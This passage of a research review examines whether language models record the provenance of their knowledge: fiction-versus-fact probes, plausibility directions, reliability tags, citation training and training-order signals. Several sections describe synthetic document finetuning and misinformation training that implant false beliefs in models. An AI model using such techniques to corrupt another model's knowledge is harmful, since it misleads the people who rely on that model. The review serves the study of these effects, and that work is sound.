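| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.5 points | 78.0 points |

The figures are gaps in the average probability of "real". They are somewhat inflated because the researchers had removed names that the models misjudged, but familiarity alone can't explain them. A model that judged only by familiarity would rate Harry Potter as more real than an unknown drug, whereas Llama rated the group of unknown drugs as more real than the group of fictional characters.

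The models evidently know that Harry Potter is fictional. But this may be a stored fact, like Conan Doyle's authorship of Sherlock Holmes, that the model retrieves when a question contains the word "fictional". A mark of provenance would also be present when the model is asked only which school Harry Potter attended.

Nutter and colleagues also applied truth probes, trained on unrelated factual statements, to statements that these things exist. On Qwen, the probes gave real things an average probability of 76% and made-up things 45%, a gap of about 30 points, compared with 87 for the direct question. The probes still ranked statements about real things above statements about fictional ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84. This is some evidence that fictional status affects activations even when the model isn't asked about it directly. But a statement that something exists is already about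 whether it is real, and the real and fictional names were not matched for familiarity.

An older experiment shows that a model can recognise fiction when asked and otherwise ignore that it is fiction. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from that period make up concepts in 17 academic subjects and write multiple-choice questions about them. Other models then answered the questions, which have no real answers. Their choices matched the answer given by the model that wrote the question 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Agreement rose to 86% when the question-writing model had first written a textbook-style paragraph about the concept, although the answering models never saw the paragraph.

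Presumably the models could identify which option sounded most like the right answer. In questions based on a paragraph, for example, the "correct" option was often the longest, though picking the longest alone would not have reached 86%.

The researchers then added a fifth option stating that the concept did not exist. Models chose it much less often than they identified the paragraphs as fictional when asked whether the paragraphs described a real concept. The tests are not quite equivalent, because a whole paragraph gives a model more to judge by than a short question does. The original instructions also told models to answer with only a letter, which discourages objections. These models are old, so the result does not show how often current ones make the mistake. But it does separate two of the standards used throughout this report. Models could often report that a concept was unreal,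 yet this had little influence on their answers when the question assumed the concept was real.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A probe for fiction may be picking up plausibility as well as familiarity. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent plausibility, using sentences in four categories. Their example is chilling a drink, which is probable with ice, improbable with snow, impossible with fire, and inconceivable with yesterday, because those words do not describe an event.

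For each pair of categories, the researchers subtracted the activations at the full stop of a sentence in one category from those of its counterpart in the other, then averaged the differences over many sentence pairs. This gave a direction such as "probable minus impossible". They tested each direction on new sentence pairs by checking which sentence scored higher along it. Some of the new sentences broke different rules from the original ones. For example, the original inconceivable sentences misused an abstract noun, as in baking a cake inside a sigh, while a new one had a laptop buying a teacher.

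In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions identified a sentence's category at least as well as the sentence's probability did. This held even for pairs designed to mislead. One such pair contrasted research "funded by the microscope", which is nonsense made of related words, with research "funded by the traveler", which is merely unlikely. Results in smaller models were mixed.

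The distinctions appeared in the same order over training, from early to late layers, and from small to large models. Models first distinguished inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible ones, then probable from improbable ones, and finally improbable from impossible ones. Young children also find this last distinction difficult.

To compare the models with people, the researchers used three of the directions to predict what share of adults would call an event possible. They fitted the prediction on people's answers about other events. These examples come from Gemma 2-9B:

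| Someone is about to … | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The directions reflected both people's confident answers and their uncertainty, giving five days without sleep an intermediate score. Across the three sets of human judgements, they generally predicted people's answers better than sentence probability did, and better than other sets of three directions, including random ones. The directions may also influence what a model writes. When Lepori and colleagues steered Gemma 2-2B towards "impossible", it completed "Someone fed the child with a" with phrases such as "new song" instead of "spoon". The researchers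 call this evidence preliminary, and they compared the steered text only with unsteered text, not with text steered in a random direction.

However, being fictional is different from being impossible. Realistic novels mostly describe probable events, such as people marrying badly or running out of money. A physics textbook can also describe an impossible event as an example of what cannot happen. A direction for impossibility would therefore pick out dragons but miss most of the events in *Middlemarch*.

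### Familiar fiction against familiar fact

So far the evidence favours the view that models track familiarity and plausibility rather than marking fiction in general. Probes detect whether a model recognises a name and whether an event could happen, and these two properties can explain most of the apparent sensitivity to fiction. The best evidence for a general mark is that models call Harry Potter fictional despite knowing the name well, but a stored fact that Harry Potter is fictional would produce the same answer. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth also work on truth within fiction, which suggests, if anything, that models represent a fact about Hogwarts much as they represent a fact about a real school such as Eton.

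Sutradhar and Roger (2026) have come closest to a decisive test, in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. They compared 24 names from well-known fiction and 24 invented names each with a real name of the same type. This prevents a model from succeeding just because some types of things, such as wizards, are more common in fiction. But they did not match the names for familiarity, and they asked the model directly whether each thing was real or fictional.

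A better experiment would pair famous fiction with equally famous fact. Hogwarts might go with a real school and Mount Doom with a real volcano that the training data mention about as often. Researchers could count the mentions in OLMo's public training data. They should also check that the model answers simple questions about both members of a pair equally well, because mentions are only a rough guide to what it has learned. Obscure fiction paired with obscure fact would then show whether any difference persists when the model knows little about either. The sentences should be equally plausible and should not contain words such as "novel" or "character". If s is a probe's score for a sentence, the analysis could fit

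s = a + b · log(mentions) + c · plausibility + d · fiction,

where "fiction" is 1 for sentences about fictional things and 0 for the rest. If familiarity and plausibility do all the work, d should be close to zero.

Even a large d could mislead, since names from fiction tend to occur near words about films and books. So does the name of the *Titanic*, which was a real ship. A probe that classifies the *Titanic* as fiction has learned to detect association with films. Researchers would also need to train the probe on some fictional works and test it on others, including realistic novels, so that it can't succeed by recognising words specific to the Harry Potter books.

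If the probe passed these tests, the next step would be to add or remove the fiction direction and compare the effects with those of a random direction. Adding it during a plain question about a real volcano should make the model treat the volcano as part of a story, and removing it during a question about Mount Doom should make the model discuss Mount Doom as a real place.

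## Source labels attached to training documents

In existing training data, a source's reputation, its style and the fame of its subjects tend to go together, so it is hard to separate the effect of a text being fiction from the effect of its subjects being familiar. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing new documents, labelling each with a source and training a model on them. They then know which claims appear under each source, how often they appear and whether they are true. Such experiments can test whether a model learns more readily from a source whose earlier claims were accurate, and whether it can later identify the document from which it learned a fact.

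### Tags that predict accuracy

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on facts about 4,000 famous people, replacing most of their names with random strings. Short definitions linked a string to a person. Each definition began with a tag, also a random string. One tag always marked correct definitions and another always marked incorrect ones. The tags meant nothing to the model beforehand, so if it treated them differently, it had learned to do so in this training.

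Suppose the reliable tag is "qwerty" and the unreliable one is "asdfgh". The first stage trains the model on "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" and, in separate documents, on questions about xyz with answers that fit Cleopatra, for example that xyz was a queen. It also includes "asdfgh abc Socrates", but the answers about abc don't fit Socrates, since they place abc in the United Kingdom. Remembering a definition therefore helps the model predict the answers only if the definition is tagged "qwerty".

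The researchers had six questions about each person, covering facts such as occupation, nationality and date of birth. They trained the model on five and held back the sixth. The model did better on the held-back questions when it had read a reliable definition than when it had read none. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had learned something from the unreliable definitions too.

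The second stage used new people and contained only definitions, such as "qwerty bgn Darwin" and "asdfgh qwe Curie". With no questions in the training data, nothing showed whether these definitions were right, and treating the tags differently no longer helped the model predict its training text. The researchers then asked the model what bgn and qwe did. A model that had learned both definitions equally well would answer "scientist" both times. A model that had learned only the definition tagged "qwerty" would call bgn a scientist but might guess "king" for qwe.

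Over 20 runs, each with new strings and tags, the model's answers agreed with a definition more often when the definition carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference "small but significant". The model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how it applied them to other questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text, though no one had designed it to.

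The gap was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind a string. But on these questions, the model did even better with definitions that had a new tag than with those that had the reliable tag. It may therefore have learned to discount a bad source more than to trust a good one. The researchers could not explain why the new tag did better, and the reliable tag did better when they combined the two stages into one.

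In another version, the tags predicted accuracy only some of the time. When they were right half the time, they had no effect on the model, and their effect grew as they became more reliable. When they were right 95% of the time, the model learned the rare false definitions tagged "qwerty" better than the rare true ones tagged "asdfgh", even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. A source's record could therefore outweigh the evidence about a particular claim, much as a news outlet's name outweighed the quality of an article's sourcing.

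The effect became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in three other model families and, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on an artificial task with numbers. All the data were artificial, though, and real sources rarely carry a tag that is almost always right or almost always wrong.

### How a tag could change learning

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the list of changes to a model's weights that would most quickly raise its error on a text, so training moves the weights the opposite way. If g_D is the gradient for a definition and g_Q the gradient for a question about the same person, a small training step of size η on the definition changes the error on the question to

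L_Q(θ − η g_D) ≈ L_Q(θ) − η g_D · g_Q,

where θ stands for the weights. When the two gradients point in similar directions, g_D · g_Q is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer to the question. When they are perpendicular, the model can learn the definition's wording without getting any better at the question.

During the first stage of training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how well the gradients for definitions and questions aligned for people whose definitions the model would not train on until the second stage. The gradients were more aligned under the reliable tag than under the unreliable one. So the tag already affected how far a definition would generalise before the model learned it.

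This locates the effect in the training step but only partly explains it, since saying that the gradients align is almost the same as saying that training on the definition helps with the questions. To explain the alignment, the researchers point to the known tendency of training on small batches of text to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches agree. If this is the cause, larger batches should weaken the effect. They did, and the effect practically disappeared when a single batch contained all the data. But the model also did worse overall with large batches, so the test is inconclusive.

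Alternatively, the tags may have acquired a meaning, so that the model read the second-stage definitions as "bgn is Darwin" and "qwe isn't Curie". The researchers tried training on definitions worded with "is" and "is not". The model did better on the "is" definitions when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as a person's country. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers a related account, in which the model infers from facts elsewhere in its training data that a source is reliable.

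If the model retrieved a definition's tag each time it answered a question, a probe should be able to detect the tag. The researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations while it read questions about the strings. The probes could not tell which tag a string's definition had carried when the definitions gave the tag, string, and person in that order, as in the main experiment. A failed probe is only some evidence that the information is missing, but this result suggests that the tag influenced what the model learned without leaving a record that the model used later, much as people often remember a belief but not its source.

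The probes succeeded when the string came before the tag, as in "xyz qwerty Cleopatra". Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a model can presumably retrieve the tag from the string only if the tag followed the string in training. Whether the source could be decoded therefore depended on word order, and the model had apparently stored the source as just another thing that follows the string.

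### Famous institutions and open disclaimers

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, looked for a similar effect in more realistic documents. They used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all presuppose a chosen claim, so that the model comes to treat the claim as true. In most experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents about one false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. This often produced beliefs that resembled the model's ordinary knowledge.

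To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the finished documents while changing as little else as possible. One version attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, another to believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of authority. The model learned the claim equally well from all three. A fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which somewhat lowered the model's belief in the claim on some tests. The drop was largest when the model had to choose between two technical descriptions, one of a world where the claim was true and one of a world where it was false. This version was also more generic, so the loss of authority may not have caused the drop.

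How directly the documents supported the claim and how well they agreed with its details mattered much more than how realistic they were.

Slocum and colleagues also tried telling the model that the documents were false. One disclaimer at the top said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something untrue. A longer one also identified the false parts, and another introduced "a fake document from Makebelievistan". These warnings weakened belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible claims. The model easily recognised that the documents were false when it read them and was asked whether they were trustworthy, but this ability had little effect on what it learned from them in training.

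One instruction did prevent the model from learning the false claims. The researchers trained it on chats that began by setting out the claims, saying they were false and telling the model to pretend otherwise. When they later tested it without that instruction, it did not hold the claims. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not what it states as fact. A simpler explanation is that the model had little reason to store claims it could copy from the start of each chat. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false claims and did not prevent learning. The instruction to pretend worked only partly when it was placed at the top of a document instead of a chat.

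### Why the results differ

In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the model saw about 2,000 tagged definitions along with answers that confirmed or contradicted them, so it could learn which tag to rely on. In the rewritten documents, however, the famous institutions all supported the same claim and nothing contradicted it, so knowing the institution did not help the model predict anything that depended on whether the claim was true.

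The model might still have learned to favor famous institutions during its original training. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found similar preferences for certain writing styles. They invented 1,000 people and trained LLaMA2-7B on conflicting biographies of each. A newspaper-style version might begin "Born on May 29, 2012 in Nanjing", while a novel-style version might begin "Once upon a time" and give a different date and city. After training, the model gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style one in 63.9% of comparisons (50% would mean no preference). It also favored correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5% of comparisons, but showed no preference between newspaper and scientific-report styles.

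The model's preference for newspaper style over novel style depended on how often each style agreed with other documents. Li and colleagues varied this agreement because dates and places might have been easier for the model to extract from newspaper prose. The model did learn faster from newspaper-style text even when nothing conflicted, and its preference was strongest for birth dates (80.1%) and weak for employers (55.0%). But the preference disappeared when neutral texts supported the two styles equally often, and it reversed when they supported the novels nine times out of ten. Ease of extraction can't explain the reversal, because the styles themselves had not changed.

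They did the same with invented newspaper names, starting biographies with "According to" and the name of a newspaper. For new people, who had no supporting documents, the model tended to favour newspapers that other documents had usually supported. This is close to the result with random tags, and it suggests that source names in ordinary text can have the same effect if they predict agreement with the rest of the data. But these biographies conflicted, so the model had to favour one source over another, which it did not have to do with the documents about cake baking.

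Repetition could also hide an effect of credibility. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and independent sources that are each right with probability r all support it. After n sources, the odds that it is true are

(r / (1 − r))ⁿ.

One source that is right 90% of the time raises the probability to 90%, while one that is right 55% of the time raises it only to 55%. But 40 of the weaker sources that all agree raise it to 99.97%. Prestige would hardly matter to a reader who treated 40,000 documents as independent. One procedure produced all the documents about cake baking, so they were not independent, but a model may not account for that.

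Even with far fewer documents, models can repeat a false claim so consistently that source labels have little room to make a difference. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false documents. When asked directly, the models then gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. In a game where the models had to act on what they knew, the false documents increased wrong choices by only 1.7–14.4 percentage points compared with truthful ones. A test of source credibility should therefore use few documents and include decisions as well as direct questions.

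Repetition doesn't explain why the disclaimers failed, however, because a source that admits to lying should be no more convincing after 40,000 documents. The disclaimers may have failed because the model is trained to predict a document's words whether or not a disclaimer comes first, and it can do so by learning the claim. Discounting the claim helps only if other training text depends on whether it is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included such text in their first stage, but a corpus in which every document repeats the same claim contains none. Researchers could test this explanation by first training a model on many claims, with disclaimers or institutions that reliably predict whether later documents confirm each claim, and then repeating the experiment with a new claim.

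### Training a model to cite

A model can learn less from a bad source without being able to identify which source a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to identify the source. They created 100,000 short documents, each with facts about several invented people, such as "Kyle Goodwin studied at Washington State University". Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of every surname in it, with the surnames in random order, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

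In the first stage, the researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on documents that contained their identifiers. In the second, called instruction tuning, they taught the model to answer questions about half of the documents and then give the document's identifier. They tested it on the other half, whose identifiers it had seen only in the first stage. The software restricted the model's citations to existing identifiers.

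The position of the identifier made a large difference. When it appeared only at the beginning or end of a document, the model could hardly cite documents outside the tuning set. The researchers think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document, while the test supplied a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. An identifier at the end also worked if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

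Training also had to include several versions of each document with its sentences in different orders. Copying a fact into several other documents helped the model answer questions about it but did not improve its citations.

Repeating identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Reciting the document avoided much of that damage but made each answer longer.

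Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to more natural documents: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented articles that no model had seen before. They identified each document by its title. In their simplest method, passive indexing, the title followed each chunk of the document. In active indexing, they also trained on many questions and answers written by other models. Some questions named a title and asked about the document's content, while others required answers that combined facts from several documents and cited a title after each fact.

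The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct for Qwen2.5-7B and for GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model that was given three examples of citation but no special training.

| Documents | Qwen, instruction tuning only | Qwen, passive indexing | Qwen, active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
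| Invented articles | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | – |

Active indexing was much better than passive indexing on everything except Wikipedia, but most citations were still wrong. Larger models did better, at least up to 14 billion parameters. On the invented articles, citations kept improving until the generated text was 16 times as long as the originals.

In the main experiment, active indexing added about seven times as much text as the original documents contained and increased training from 43 to 320 hours of processor time. Training on the invented articles alone also made the model much worse at predicting Wikipedia text, but the citations did not cause this, since plain training on the same articles made it slightly worse still. Once trained, the model can cite without searching for documents, which saves time and computing on every question.

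### Recalling a source and guessing one

A model can cite the correct source by guessing it from the question, without recalling where it learned the answer. If someone asks about Copenhagen, "the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen" is a good guess whether or not the model learned the answer there. Huang and colleagues tested a Llama model with a billion parameters that had been instruction-tuned on how to cite but not trained on the labelled articles themselves. It cited the right Wikipedia page for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% of them correctly, so some of its correct citations came with wrong answers.

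Meaningless identifiers are the hardest to guess. Khalifa and colleagues repeated their experiment with random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, and the model still gave the right number first for 39.8% of its correct answers. A random guess among 100,000 such numbers would almost never be right, so nearly all of the 39.8% must be recall.

Surnames could have helped the model guess the original identifiers. To check this, the researchers compared the ten likeliest identifiers for pairs of questions about people with the same surname, using the measure

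J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of identifiers on both lists by the number on either. A model that relied on the surname would produce similar lists, with J close to 1. The average was 0.08, about what two lists of ten would score if they shared one or two entries.

Titles are easier to guess because they describe their documents. Huang and colleagues therefore ranked the titles of all 6,822 invented articles by how closely they resembled each question and its answer. Citations were correct 55.9% of the time when the right title was among the closest matches, and 40.0% of the time when hundreds of other titles were closer. Resemblance evidently helps, but a model relying on it alone would have done far worse in the harder cases.

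Some of the mistakes were clearly guesses. When asked for the date of Copenhagen's last basketball game of the 2023 season, the model gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" rather than the invented article about intramural sports that the date came from. In 6.2% of cases, the model instead cited the right document but gave the wrong answer.

Even recalling an identifier is different from remembering an encounter with a document. In training, the identifier appeared as text after the fact, often many times, and the model learned to produce it the same way it learned the fact. The model is more like a student who has memorised a reading list than someone who remembers where they were when they read a book.

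### What this means for ordinary models

These experiments show that a language model can store a link between a fact and its source when training rewards it for that. They don't show that ordinary training creates such links. Passive indexing provides better evidence about ordinary training, because ordinary documents often contain their titles too. Huang and colleagues tested how often models trained on the invented articles could name the right title when given either the article itself or only a question and its answer.

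| What the model was given | Passive indexing | Passive indexing, more repetitions | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repeating the documents taught the model to match whole articles to their titles, but it did not teach the model to match individual facts to those titles. An ordinary model might likewise recognise a page of a book without being able to identify that book as the source of a particular fact.

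The models in the first table that received only instruction tuning help rule out the explanation that ordinary models know their sources but have never learned to report them. These models had practised citing, yet they named the right scientific paper less than 1% of the time. They were small, but GPT-4.1 also cited none of the same papers correctly, even though it scored 93% for answer accuracy. Its citation score may slightly understate what it knows about its sources, because it had to produce the exact title without a list to choose from. It may also have learned many of the answers from other texts, in which case the expected paper was not its source.

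This last problem applies to any citation from memory. Huang and colleagues distinguish the document that supports an answer from the documents that most influenced the model, and cite research showing that these often differ. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, each fact appeared in only one document, so the two were usually the same. Suppose the sentence about the lighthouse at Tarrow Head appeared in a novel, a forum post and an encyclopedia. A model trained to cite could correctly name the encyclopedia as containing the sentence, even if it had learned the date mainly from the novel.

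## The order in which facts were learned

A model is trained on documents in a particular order, so when it learned a fact is part of that fact's provenance, even for unlabeled documents. If the model's weights preserved that order, it could distinguish facts it learned early from those it learned late, even if it could not tell whether a fact came from a novel or an encyclopedia.

*Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) looked for a trace of the order in which models learned facts, using models whose training history the researchers controlled. The data were questions and answers about famous people, with random strings in place of their names. The experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, which Krasheninnikov also led, used the same kind of data.

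### Six groups of names

The researchers divided 16,000 people into six similar groups and trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group at a time, with five passes over each. A second version used phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" as names and varied the wording of the sentences much more.

After the sixth stage, they gave the model a question of a kind it had not seen in training, such as "What does xyz mean?", and recorded its activations before it answered. All the names had the same number of tokens, so the researchers could compare activations at matching positions. For each stage k, they calculated the average

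c_k = (1/n) Σ hᵢ,

where the hᵢ are the activations for n names from that stage. Averaging cancels most of what is specific to individual names and keeps what the names from one stage have in common.

To build an axis, the researchers took the difference between the averages for the first and last stages. They did this for four wordings of the question in each of two training runs, then averaged the eight differences. If later stages have higher values, the axis and a stage's position on it are

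a = average of (c₆ − c₁),  position of stage k = c_k · a / |a|.

This method pushes the first and last stages apart, so the evidence comes from the four stages in between. Those four fell in training order in all four runs that the researchers plotted, including two that they had not used to build the axis. Four stages would fall in the right order by chance one time in 24. An axis built only from stages 5 and 6 also put all six stages in order, but axes built from stages 1 and 2 or from stages 2 and 3 put some neighbouring stages in the wrong order.

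The averages lay roughly on a straight line in this projection and on a slight curve in another. They differed from one another far less than individual names did. The plane that best captured the differences between the six averages accounted for only 1.13% of the total variation in the activations.

### The stage of a single name

The six averages could line up even if individual names from different stages overlapped too much to tell apart, so the researchers trained linear probes on 80% of the names from two stages and tested them on the other 20%. A probe could distinguish the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones.

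The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, when the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, when it had not trained on them at all, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels. The effect also appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, the probe was about 85% accurate.

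To test whether a model could report the stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained one on just two groups in turn. They then used some of the names to train it further to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage a name came from. On the remaining names, it was right 79.8% of the time. A model can therefore learn to use this information to report the stage, but whether it could do so without such training remains open. The researchers don't claim that models use the information when they answer ordinary questions, and they report no intervention along the axis. By the three standards, the stage is decodable and can become reportable, but nobody has shown that models use it.

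The signal belongs mostly to the name, not to individual facts about it. In another experiment, every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions in each. One person's birth might come up in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes could identify the stage in which a particular question had appeared only about 60% of the time. When the researchers trained the model further on all the data mixed together, this weak signal disappeared, while part of the signal for names survived:

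| What the probe had to identify | Before mixed training | After mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| First or last stage, random strings as names | over 90% | about 63% |
| First or last stage, phrases as names | about 80% | about 60% |
| Stage in which a particular question appeared | about 60% | no better than guessing |

This matters for provenance because sources belong to individual claims. If a model learned someone's birthplace from an early document and their occupation from a late one, this signal would be little help in telling which document each fact came from.

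### First learning or latest exposure

The axis could mark when the model was first trained on a name or when it was last trained on it. To find out which, the researchers repeated one of the six groups as a seventh stage. That group moved to the most recent end, so the axis does not mark when a name was first learned. Groups that had followed it in training sometimes moved with it and ended up in reverse order, although the model had not been trained on them again.

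A group's position reflects how thoroughly the model learned it as well as how recently. When one group had 15 training passes instead of five, it moved further towards the recent end. The six groups stayed in order, but the researchers expect that a large enough difference in training would reverse the order of two of them.

The mixed training, which lasted 30 passes, is harder to explain. By the end, the model had seen all six groups equally recently, but their averages were still in the original order, though closer together. Perhaps the axis tracks the average time of all exposures. The first and last groups start 25 passes apart on average, and each mixed pass adds an exposure at the same time for both. After m mixed passes, the gap would be

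5 × 25 / (5 + m),

or 12.5 after five passes and 3.6 after thirty. The probes' accuracy should therefore have kept falling, but it stayed mostly flat after the first few passes. The researchers doubt this account for the same reason and leave the exact meaning of the axis open. They suggest that training may simply have no reason to remove a distinction that does no harm.

In saved copies of the model from earlier stages, names it had not yet seen lay at the opposite end of the axis from the most recent names, with older names in between, which links the axis to familiarity. By the fourth stage, the oldest names were indistinguishable from unseen ones on this axis. A second axis, built from the difference between unseen names and names from the first stage, separated these two groups and still put the stages in order. A probe for whether a model recognises a name might therefore partly measure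 the same signal as a probe for when it learned the name.

### Simpler explanations

Recently learned names might produce larger activations or more confident answers, and a probe could detect these differences instead of the training order. The researchers tested such explanations on a model trained in two stages. At the last token of the question, activations were 4.5% larger on average for names from the second stage. But at an earlier position, where the average size was the same for both stages to two decimal places, a probe still identified the stage about 70% of the time.

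The researchers then controlled for two sets of properties. The first set had six properties of the activations, including their size, largest value and spread. The second had seven properties of the scores the model gave to possible next tokens, including entropy, one measure of confidence. For each set, the researchers sorted the names into narrow bins by the combination of all its properties and kept equal numbers from both stages in each bin. A probe trained on the remaining names could no longer benefit from, for example, large activations being more common in one stage. Balancing discards data, so they compared this probe with one trained on a random sample of the same size.

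Balancing either set of properties lowered the probes' accuracy clearly below that of the random sample at only about two of the last ten token positions. The researchers also had the model write 20 continuations from each position and balanced the names by how uncertain and varied the continuations were. This lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions, but the probes remained well above chance. Confidence therefore explains some of the signal, though apparently not most of it. Each set of properties was balanced separately, so a combination might explain more.

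*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a post, proposes a related explanation. It reports that activations in the second half of Llama-3.2-1B, except the last layer, encode fairly well how strongly the model had expected the current token. If the model expects the pieces of a recently learned name more strongly, a probe could use that to detect recency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the names by how likely the model had found the earlier tokens, and this had almost no effect at most positions, which is good evidence against the post's explanation as a full account.

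The number of exposures can't explain the order in the main experiment, because every group had five passes. Outside a controlled experiment, it would be a serious confound. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) connects how models represent facts to how often the relevant terms appear in the training data, and some names appear thousands of times more often than others. If increasing the passes from five to 15 visibly moves a group, a thousandfold difference in frequency could hide any effect of order.

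Activation size and simple measures of confidence do not fully explain the remaining signal. It could still reflect something like how fresh or well established a name is, which no single statistic captures. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a process that might contribute to this signal. They trained a transformer on biographies of invented people and then only on new people. Learning the new facts shifted the representations of the old ones in the same direction, which could temporarily hide the old facts. Smaller changes specific to each old fact also built up and slowly eroded it.

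The slow changes might separate the stages, though a shift that affects all names alike can't. A name from the first stage has been through five later stages of training and a name from the last stage through none, so the representations of older names could have changed more, even if the model doesn't store when it learned them. Palit and colleagues did not test this, and these changes alone would not obviously explain why the order persists through mixed training.

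Their result is also relevant to why the axis pointed in roughly the same direction in runs with different names and different kinds of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in Llama before they trained it, because they would expect separate runs to create different directions. But all the runs started from the same weights and taught similar facts, so they might instead have pushed the activations in similar directions.

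### How people judge when something happened

People don't seem to store dates with their memories either. Friedman (1993), in *Memory for the time of past events*, reviewed the research and found no single natural code for time in human memory. People mostly work out when something happened from what else they remember, such as the season or where they were living. They can also judge roughly how long ago it was, probably from something like the memory's strength or vividness. The training-order axis resembles this second method more than the first. The random names gave the model no clues to a date, whereas an ordinary news story often mentions events that provide them.

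Judgements based on distance become less precise for older events. Friedman and Huttenlocher (1997), in *Memory for the Time of "60 Minutes" Stories and News Events*, found that people could tell apart the times of stories from a television programme if they were from the past month or two, but mostly not if they were older. The model's earliest stages were likewise the hardest to tell apart. People in the study did date major news events accurately however old they were, presumably because they could connect these events to other things they knew.

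Repetition, however, has an effect on people that strength alone can't explain. Sherman and Yousif's *An Illusion of Time* found in six experiments that people remember repeated experiences better but place their first occurrence further back in time, by as much as 25%. On the model's axis, more training moves a group towards the recent end, as expected if the axis measures strength. The comparison is loose because the people were asked when something *first* happened and the model was not. But people can also, to some extent, judge the first and latest occurrences of a repeated item separately, and a single position on an axis can't represent both.

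### From staged training to ordinary training

The model made five passes over a few thousand names, whereas in ordinary pretraining a model sees most documents once or a few times. Repeating examples was not essential, since the researchers got the same probe accuracy when each name appeared in 20 different examples and the model saw each example once. But all 20 examples still fell within one stage of training. In pretraining, developers usually shuffle the documents, so mentions of a person are spread over the whole run and the model doesn't learn about that person at any single time.

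Concentrated training may also exaggerate such signals. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that further training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's activations, and that researchers can read these biases with simple tools. A bias towards the subject as a whole wouldn't distinguish the six groups, because they covered the same kinds of facts. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that ordinary training leaves equally clear traces.

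Pretraining leaves some trace of the order of the training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this trace to test whether one model derives from another. They correlated the place of passages in the recorded training order of the Pythia and OLMo models with the probability the finished model gave each passage. Later passages had slightly higher probabilities. The order of OLMo's first pass through its data was still detectable after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens of reshuffled text, much as the order of the six groups remained detectable after mixed training.

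However, the correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, order accounts for only 1% of the variation in the passages' ranking by probability. Across hundreds of thousands of passages, that is enough to identify a model's training run, but it gives almost no information about when the model saw any one passage. The test also uses only the model's output probabilities, not its internals, so it doesn't show that pretraining creates the axis that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found.

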